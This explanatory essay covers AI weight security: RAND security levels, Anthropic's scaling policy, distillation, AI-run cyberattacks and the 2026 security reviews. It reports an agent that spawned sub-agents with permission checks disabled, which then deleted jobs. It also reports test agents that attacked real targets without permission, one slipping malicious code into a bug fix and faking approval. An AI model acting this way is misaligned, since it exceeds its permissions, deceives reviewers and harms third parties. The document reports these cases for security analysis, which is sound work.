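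Later revisions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept the RAND levels in the same place. The table summarizes version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on July 8.

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or improve on them | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
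| Replacing the rare expertise needed for new chemical or biological weapons | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use | Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" |
| Possible sabotage by AI systems with sensitive access | Publish the state of capabilities, monitoring and risk | Monitoring and restricted access, with no RAND level |
| Automating or dramatically speeding up AI research | Ambitious "moonshot" security research and central logs of all critical AI development | Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" |

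SL4 appears only in the industry column, and SL5 does not appear at all. The moonshot projects are meant to find ways to stop the world's best-resourced attackers, but Anthropic commits only to doing the research, not to reaching a particular level by a particular date. Its published security goals are targets it will grade itself on, "not hard commitments".

Anthropic has also changed the conditions for applying SL4. In version 3.0, the threshold for new weapons was a model that could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing. Since May 2026, the threshold has been a model that could substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, which looks harder to reach. But the weapons now need only be as destructive as COVID-19, whereas the earlier version required harm far beyond that.

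For AI research, version 3.0 set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if progress has doubled for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Anthropic would not count a model that greatly speeds up the work if other factors keep overall progress constant, though a thief might still find such a model very useful.

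### Does the SL5 problem excuse a company from SL4?

RAND describes only SL5 as "currently not possible". That supports Anthropic's general point that a single company can't reach some security goals, but it doesn't justify stopping at ASL-3, because SL4, which Anthropic recommends, lies in between. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, cited a *Financial Times* report and put Anthropic at or just below SL3, well short of SL5.

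One can separately argue that SL4 is too much for one company to take on alone. RAND's output limits are hard to reconcile with running a popular chatbot, and confidential computing for AI chips was still immature in 2024. A company that accepted these constraints alone could lose customers and researchers to less careful rivals. But supporting this argument about cost and competition would require figures for SL4, which Anthropic's announcement did not give.

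Its broader collective-action argument is that if careful companies pause while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research at the frontier. This argument applies more strongly to pausing than to security, because a company that guards its weights can keep training and selling models, although more slowly, and it protects a very expensive asset. Society does benefit less from that security if a thief can steal an equally good model from another company, so the benefit is largest when one company is clearly ahead.

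Anthropic accepts that last point in an appendix. If it has or will soon have a model that meets the AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such a case, it will match them or delay. Neither commitment applies in a close race where at least one rival has weak security, the situation the collective action argument describes. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it might also pause in other cases, but did not promise to.

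Even SL4 may fall short of what Anthropic wants for automated AI research. Anthropic asks developers to show that theft, even by users backed by a top-tier state, would not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. In RAND's scheme, only SL5 is meant to stop such states' top-priority operations, and a model that could automate AI research is an obvious target for such an operation.

Anthropic's approach is to match security to the strongest plausible attackers outside a "credible" industry-wide safety regime. Members of the regime would not count as threats to one another's weights. SL4 could therefore be enough if the most capable states joined, but no such regime exists.

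Version 3.0 improved reporting. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and must discuss whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry at any threshold it has crossed. If a model has reached the AI research threshold and the public report leaves out important information, an outside reviewer must see the full version. The GovAI staff member who reviewed Google DeepMind's framework suggested that the company make similar commitments. Disclosing a security gap puts pressure on a company to close it, but the policy allows Anthropic to continue development while the gap remains.

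### Governments: published plans, few named levels

Governments have mostly required companies to publish safety plans. Anthropic's February 2026 announcement cites California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as examples.

In European policy work, RAND's levels appear most clearly in a sample policy that METR wrote for an imaginary developer. This *Safety and Security Framework* requires security that meets "at least RAND SL3". It is probably the older of two samples with that title, which METR based on the third draft of the EU code. The newer *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), updated that August, draws mainly on the code's Safety and Security chapter. METR cautions that the newer sample may not fully follow the code, so neither template shows what the EU requires.

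OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is more useful evidence of how companies understand the rules. OpenAI wrote it to meet both the California law and the EU code. It contains no RAND level, so OpenAI evidently thinks it can comply without one.

In late 2026, AI companies in the United States still largely chose their own security levels. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, November 30, 2026) argued that Washington should treat the security of frontier AI companies as a national security responsibility and stop leaving it to private business decisions. That would address one of Anthropic's complaints.

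### From levels to requirements, and from weights to ideas

The SL5 Standard, published in May 2026, is one of two works from that year that extend RAND's scheme. It turns the highest level into a set of requirements, whereas Google DeepMind adopted RAND's goals but left the measures open. An auditor can check a system against written requirements, but passing that check doesn't by itself show that the system would survive a top-priority state operation.

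RAND's July study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applies the same method to the ideas behind AI models. It describes 44 attack vectors, six more than the 2024 report, and defines its own five security levels. Some of the best protections for weights do little to protect ideas. Output limits, for instance, can't stop an engineer from taking a memorized training method to a new job. A company could therefore reach SL4 for its weights and still lose the knowledge it needs to stay ahead.

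## How the estimates compare with what has happened since

Each of RAND's scores is the chance that a single operation succeeds. Outsiders don't know how many operations attackers have tried, so nobody can check the scores against real success rates. Events since 2024 do show which attacks people attempt and what some of them cost, and they give some idea of how well the leading companies guard their weights.

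### No public theft

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large international group of experts, found no confirmed public case of model weight theft as of December 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic said the incidents they acknowledged in 2026 did not reach model weights either.

How much an absence of reported thefts should lower an estimate of the risk depends on what share of thefts would become public. Suppose someone in 2024 put the chance of a theft by the end of 2026 at 50 percent. Hearing of none by then should lower that estimate only to about 47 percent if nine thefts in ten stay secret, but to about 17 percent if just two in ten do.

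A gang that sold or published the weights would soon reveal the theft, although one that collected a ransom might not. A state would probably use its copy secretly. The lack of reported thefts is therefore better evidence against theft by criminals than by states.

It still doesn't show that RAND scored criminals too high. RAND gave OC3 operations a better than 60 percent chance with 13 attack vectors, but only of getting closer to the weights at an average technology company. It did not estimate how often gangs try.

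Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, includes two incidents that show how a company can miss what happens on its own systems. In one, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, contractors at data-labeling vendors exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software use a model. For about two weeks they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip, after the flaw had been open for several weeks, and contained it within 90 minutes.

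*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post that reviews the company's report, describes the other incident. An employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic found out because one of them deleted many jobs. A thief who only copied files would not have left that clue, though copying weights would have run into other controls, such as limits on outgoing data.

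### Distillation is common, but it is not weight theft

In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that AI companies based in China were distilling US frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). CyberScoop reported that Anthropic has accused seven labs in China, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Xiaomi and Zhipu, of distillation attacks since February.

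RAND had given distillation a 20 to 40 percent chance of success for OC3 and OC4 (a score of 2) and a 40 to 60 percent chance for OC5 (a score of 3). The accusations don't show that these scores were too low. If seven labs each made one independent attempt with a 30 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 92 percent.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and gets a real improvement on tests of high-risk skills such as coding, hacking and biology. A lab could succeed by this definition and still have a much weaker model than the one it copied.

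A distilled model has its own weights. Its makers need a base model, computing power and skilled staff, and they can teach it only what the collected answers reveal. Someone who steals the original weights gets the whole model, including abilities those answers would not show. The developer can also respond to distillation while it is under way, for example by closing accounts, but has no control over stolen weights.

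Anthropic has tried to make its models' answers less useful for training other models. It shows users a summary of a model's reasoning, and a smaller model paraphrases much of the text that an agent writes between its actions. Anthropic tested these defenses by training base models on real transcripts. The defenses clearly reduced how much those models improved at coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. By the end of the period the risk report covers, the full set of defenses protected only one model, Fable 5, and Anthropic described it as "not yet highly robust".

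The performance of Chinese models is consistent with this account. A lab running stolen weights would match the original model exactly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2026 that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Distillation or the labs' own research may have helped to narrow it, but the comparison can't separate their effects.

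Anthropic expects weights to become a more attractive target as it closes off other ways to get at a model's abilities, so better defenses against distillation could lead to more attempts at theft.

### AI attackers and the $168 break-in

RAND describes its attacker classes in terms of people, months and dollars, and an AI agent changes how much an attacker can do with each. The clearest measurement comes from Zero Energy, AISI's simulation of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI gave the network strong defenses and did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

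*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a task in which each model started on a machine that could reach the network but had no login for it. The model had to recover the password hash, a scrambled form of the password, for the main administrator account in the research division. The models worked out their own methods and built or repaired the tools they needed.

GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network to hold out for much longer.

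The median cost of a run with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An OC1 operation (one amateur, several days and $1,000) could afford five runs at that price, and an OC3 operation, with $1 million, could afford nearly 6,000. Judged by time and money alone, this break-in belongs in RAND's lowest class. But the $168 covers only the use of the model, and the test conditions differed from those of a real theft.

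| Condition in the test | What it means for a real theft |
|---|---|
| AISI switched off the models' safeguards | Ordinary customers would have to get around them |
| Security software ran automatically, but no person or AI responded to alerts | A staffed security team might have stopped the attack |
| A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off | The attack was easier than on a fully protected system |
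| The systems had no patches from September 2026 or later | Some flaws may since have been fixed |
| A router error let the models reach internal services directly | They could skip breaking into the outer machines |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Unclear, since real networks have more defenses but also more neglected machines and people to deceive |
| The models had to obtain one administrator's password hash | They did not have to find several terabytes of weights and copy them out unnoticed |
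| The models worked alone | A human guide, better tools or a larger budget could improve the results |

The safeguards are a serious obstacle for an amateur, who can't buy GPT-6.2 Astra without them. Openly published models may remove that obstacle if they stay several months behind the frontier. AISI cautions that its measurement of the gap does not predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps in hacking ability.

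GPT-6 Astra did less well against real software and hardware. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a security company whose co-founder Dan Lahav co-wrote the RAND report, had the model look for zero-days. It succeeded on 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, up from 14, 15 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any "Elite" challenges. Irregular's grades don't correspond to RAND's classes, but the failure on the Elite challenges is a reason not to treat the model as the equal of a top state team.

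AI agents have also attacked real targets. In July 2026, AISI gave several models internet access with their safeguards off and ran one challenge 122 times. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the models acted against real people or organizations without permission in ten runs. In the worst case, an agent hid malicious code in a genuine bug fix for an open-source project and used a second account to fake approval of the change. It had also picked the wrong project. The attack took considerable skill, but such mistakes might alert a defender.

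Human attackers already use weaker models effectively. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers attacks between December 2025 and August 2026 that involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models. It concluded that AI lets attackers work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources.

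CyberScoop gives two examples of that speed. Attackers linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another operation used AI to search the software of network devices and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, though some of these suspected flaws may turn out to be harmless or too hard to exploit.

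If many of these findings hold up, RAND's zero-day scores are probably out of date. RAND gives OC2, the category that covers lone professional hackers, a score of 1 for bulk access to zero-days, so under its rule, defenses against such access begin at SL3. If AI gave a lone professional even a 25 percent chance of getting that access, the score would rise to 2 and the defenses would have to begin at SL2. Companies would then need them to stop ordinary hackers as well as gangs.

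AI helps less with a state's other advantages, such as legal cover, spies, physical break-ins and access built up over decades. A cheap AI attacker could therefore close much of the gap between an amateur and a gang while remaining far below OC5.

RAND did not adjust the classes for this when it reprinted them in July 2026. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which Nevo and Lahav coauthored, draws on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts. It calls for new ways of analyzing how AI changes the threats that defenders face, and for test attacks matched to particular adversaries. The paper discloses that Irregular sells such tests and could profit from the second proposal.

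### Insiders and suppliers

TechSpot reported the arrest of an OpenAI engineer on October 9, 2026, for allegedly hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer pleaded not guilty, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights.

RAND scores the planting of a portable device at 4 for OC3, the class that includes insiders. If the accusation is true, the case would be an example of that attack, but not an attempt to copy weights. A recorder in a meeting room picks up plans and research ideas, which RAND treated separately in its 2026 study. A single arrest is also too little evidence to estimate how many employees would steal if they had the chance.

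The same month, eSecurity Planet reported that the security startup Cathedral had used AI agents to enter Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. Cathedral said that this took less than 12 hours and that the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations with its models. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its program for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

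This break-in resembles RAND's vector of compromising services or equipment the company uses, which scores 1 for OC1 and 4 for OC3. RAND's definition counts it as a success only if it opened a path toward the weights, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it did. Internal messages could still help an attacker write convincing emails to employees with access to the weights. The contractors who reached Mythos Preview also got in through a supplier, and neither they nor Cathedral needed a state's resources.

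### The December 2026 security reviews

On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Faisal attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter and adds that Reuters could not independently verify the story. Anthropic objected that RAND had done the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems.

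The rating may be imprecise, because reviewers outside a company can miss both strong defenses and serious flaws, and they can't attack the systems to test them. But Anthropic's own statements point to a similar conclusion. SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, and the company says its protections are not designed to stop sophisticated ones.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* repeats that exclusion. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop sophisticated insiders or states with new chains of zero-days. It also expects the problem to grow as it adds computing sites run by providers with uneven security.

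The risk report lists ten controls on the weights. Several match RAND's SL3 benchmark, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people and a rule that only checked programs may run. Anthropic removed its caveats about six of the ten from the public version and did not say which six, so outsiders can't tell how completely the controls work. OpenAI has published less about which attackers it expects to stop, so the case for its rating depends more on the newspaper's unnamed sources.

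Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the National Security Council and has studied both companies' security closely, told the *Financial Times* that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and that this was well below what they needed against China. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that Rosen thinks it would help to isolate systems from outside networks, control suppliers more tightly and reduce employee access. These steps could slow model development. Rosen also wants the government to share classified threat assessments and expertise with the companies.

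Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, put more of the responsibility on the companies, saying they "could do a lot more and should frankly be required to". The two positions are compatible, because a company doesn't need classified information to reduce the number of people who can copy its weights, but it may need some to prepare for a state's secret methods.

If the rating is right, progress has been slow. Soon after RAND published its levels, Lisa Thiergart put most frontier companies between SL2 and SL3. By late 2026, two of the leading companies had apparently still not passed SL3. Both estimates are rough, and Thiergart's covered the industry as a whole.

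### A forecast with a date

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, uses RAND's security levels. In the scenario, the leading US company is at about SL2 in early 2026 and working toward SL3. China steals the weights of the company's best model in February 2027.

That date has not yet passed. The security levels in the December 2026 reviews are close to what the authors imagined, but that is not evidence that the theft will happen. The authors chose one plausible course of events and did not claim that a theft in that month was likely. In their story, the company detects the theft and tells the White House. A real company could do the same without telling the public, so if February 2027 passes with no news of a theft, that will be only weak evidence that none took place.
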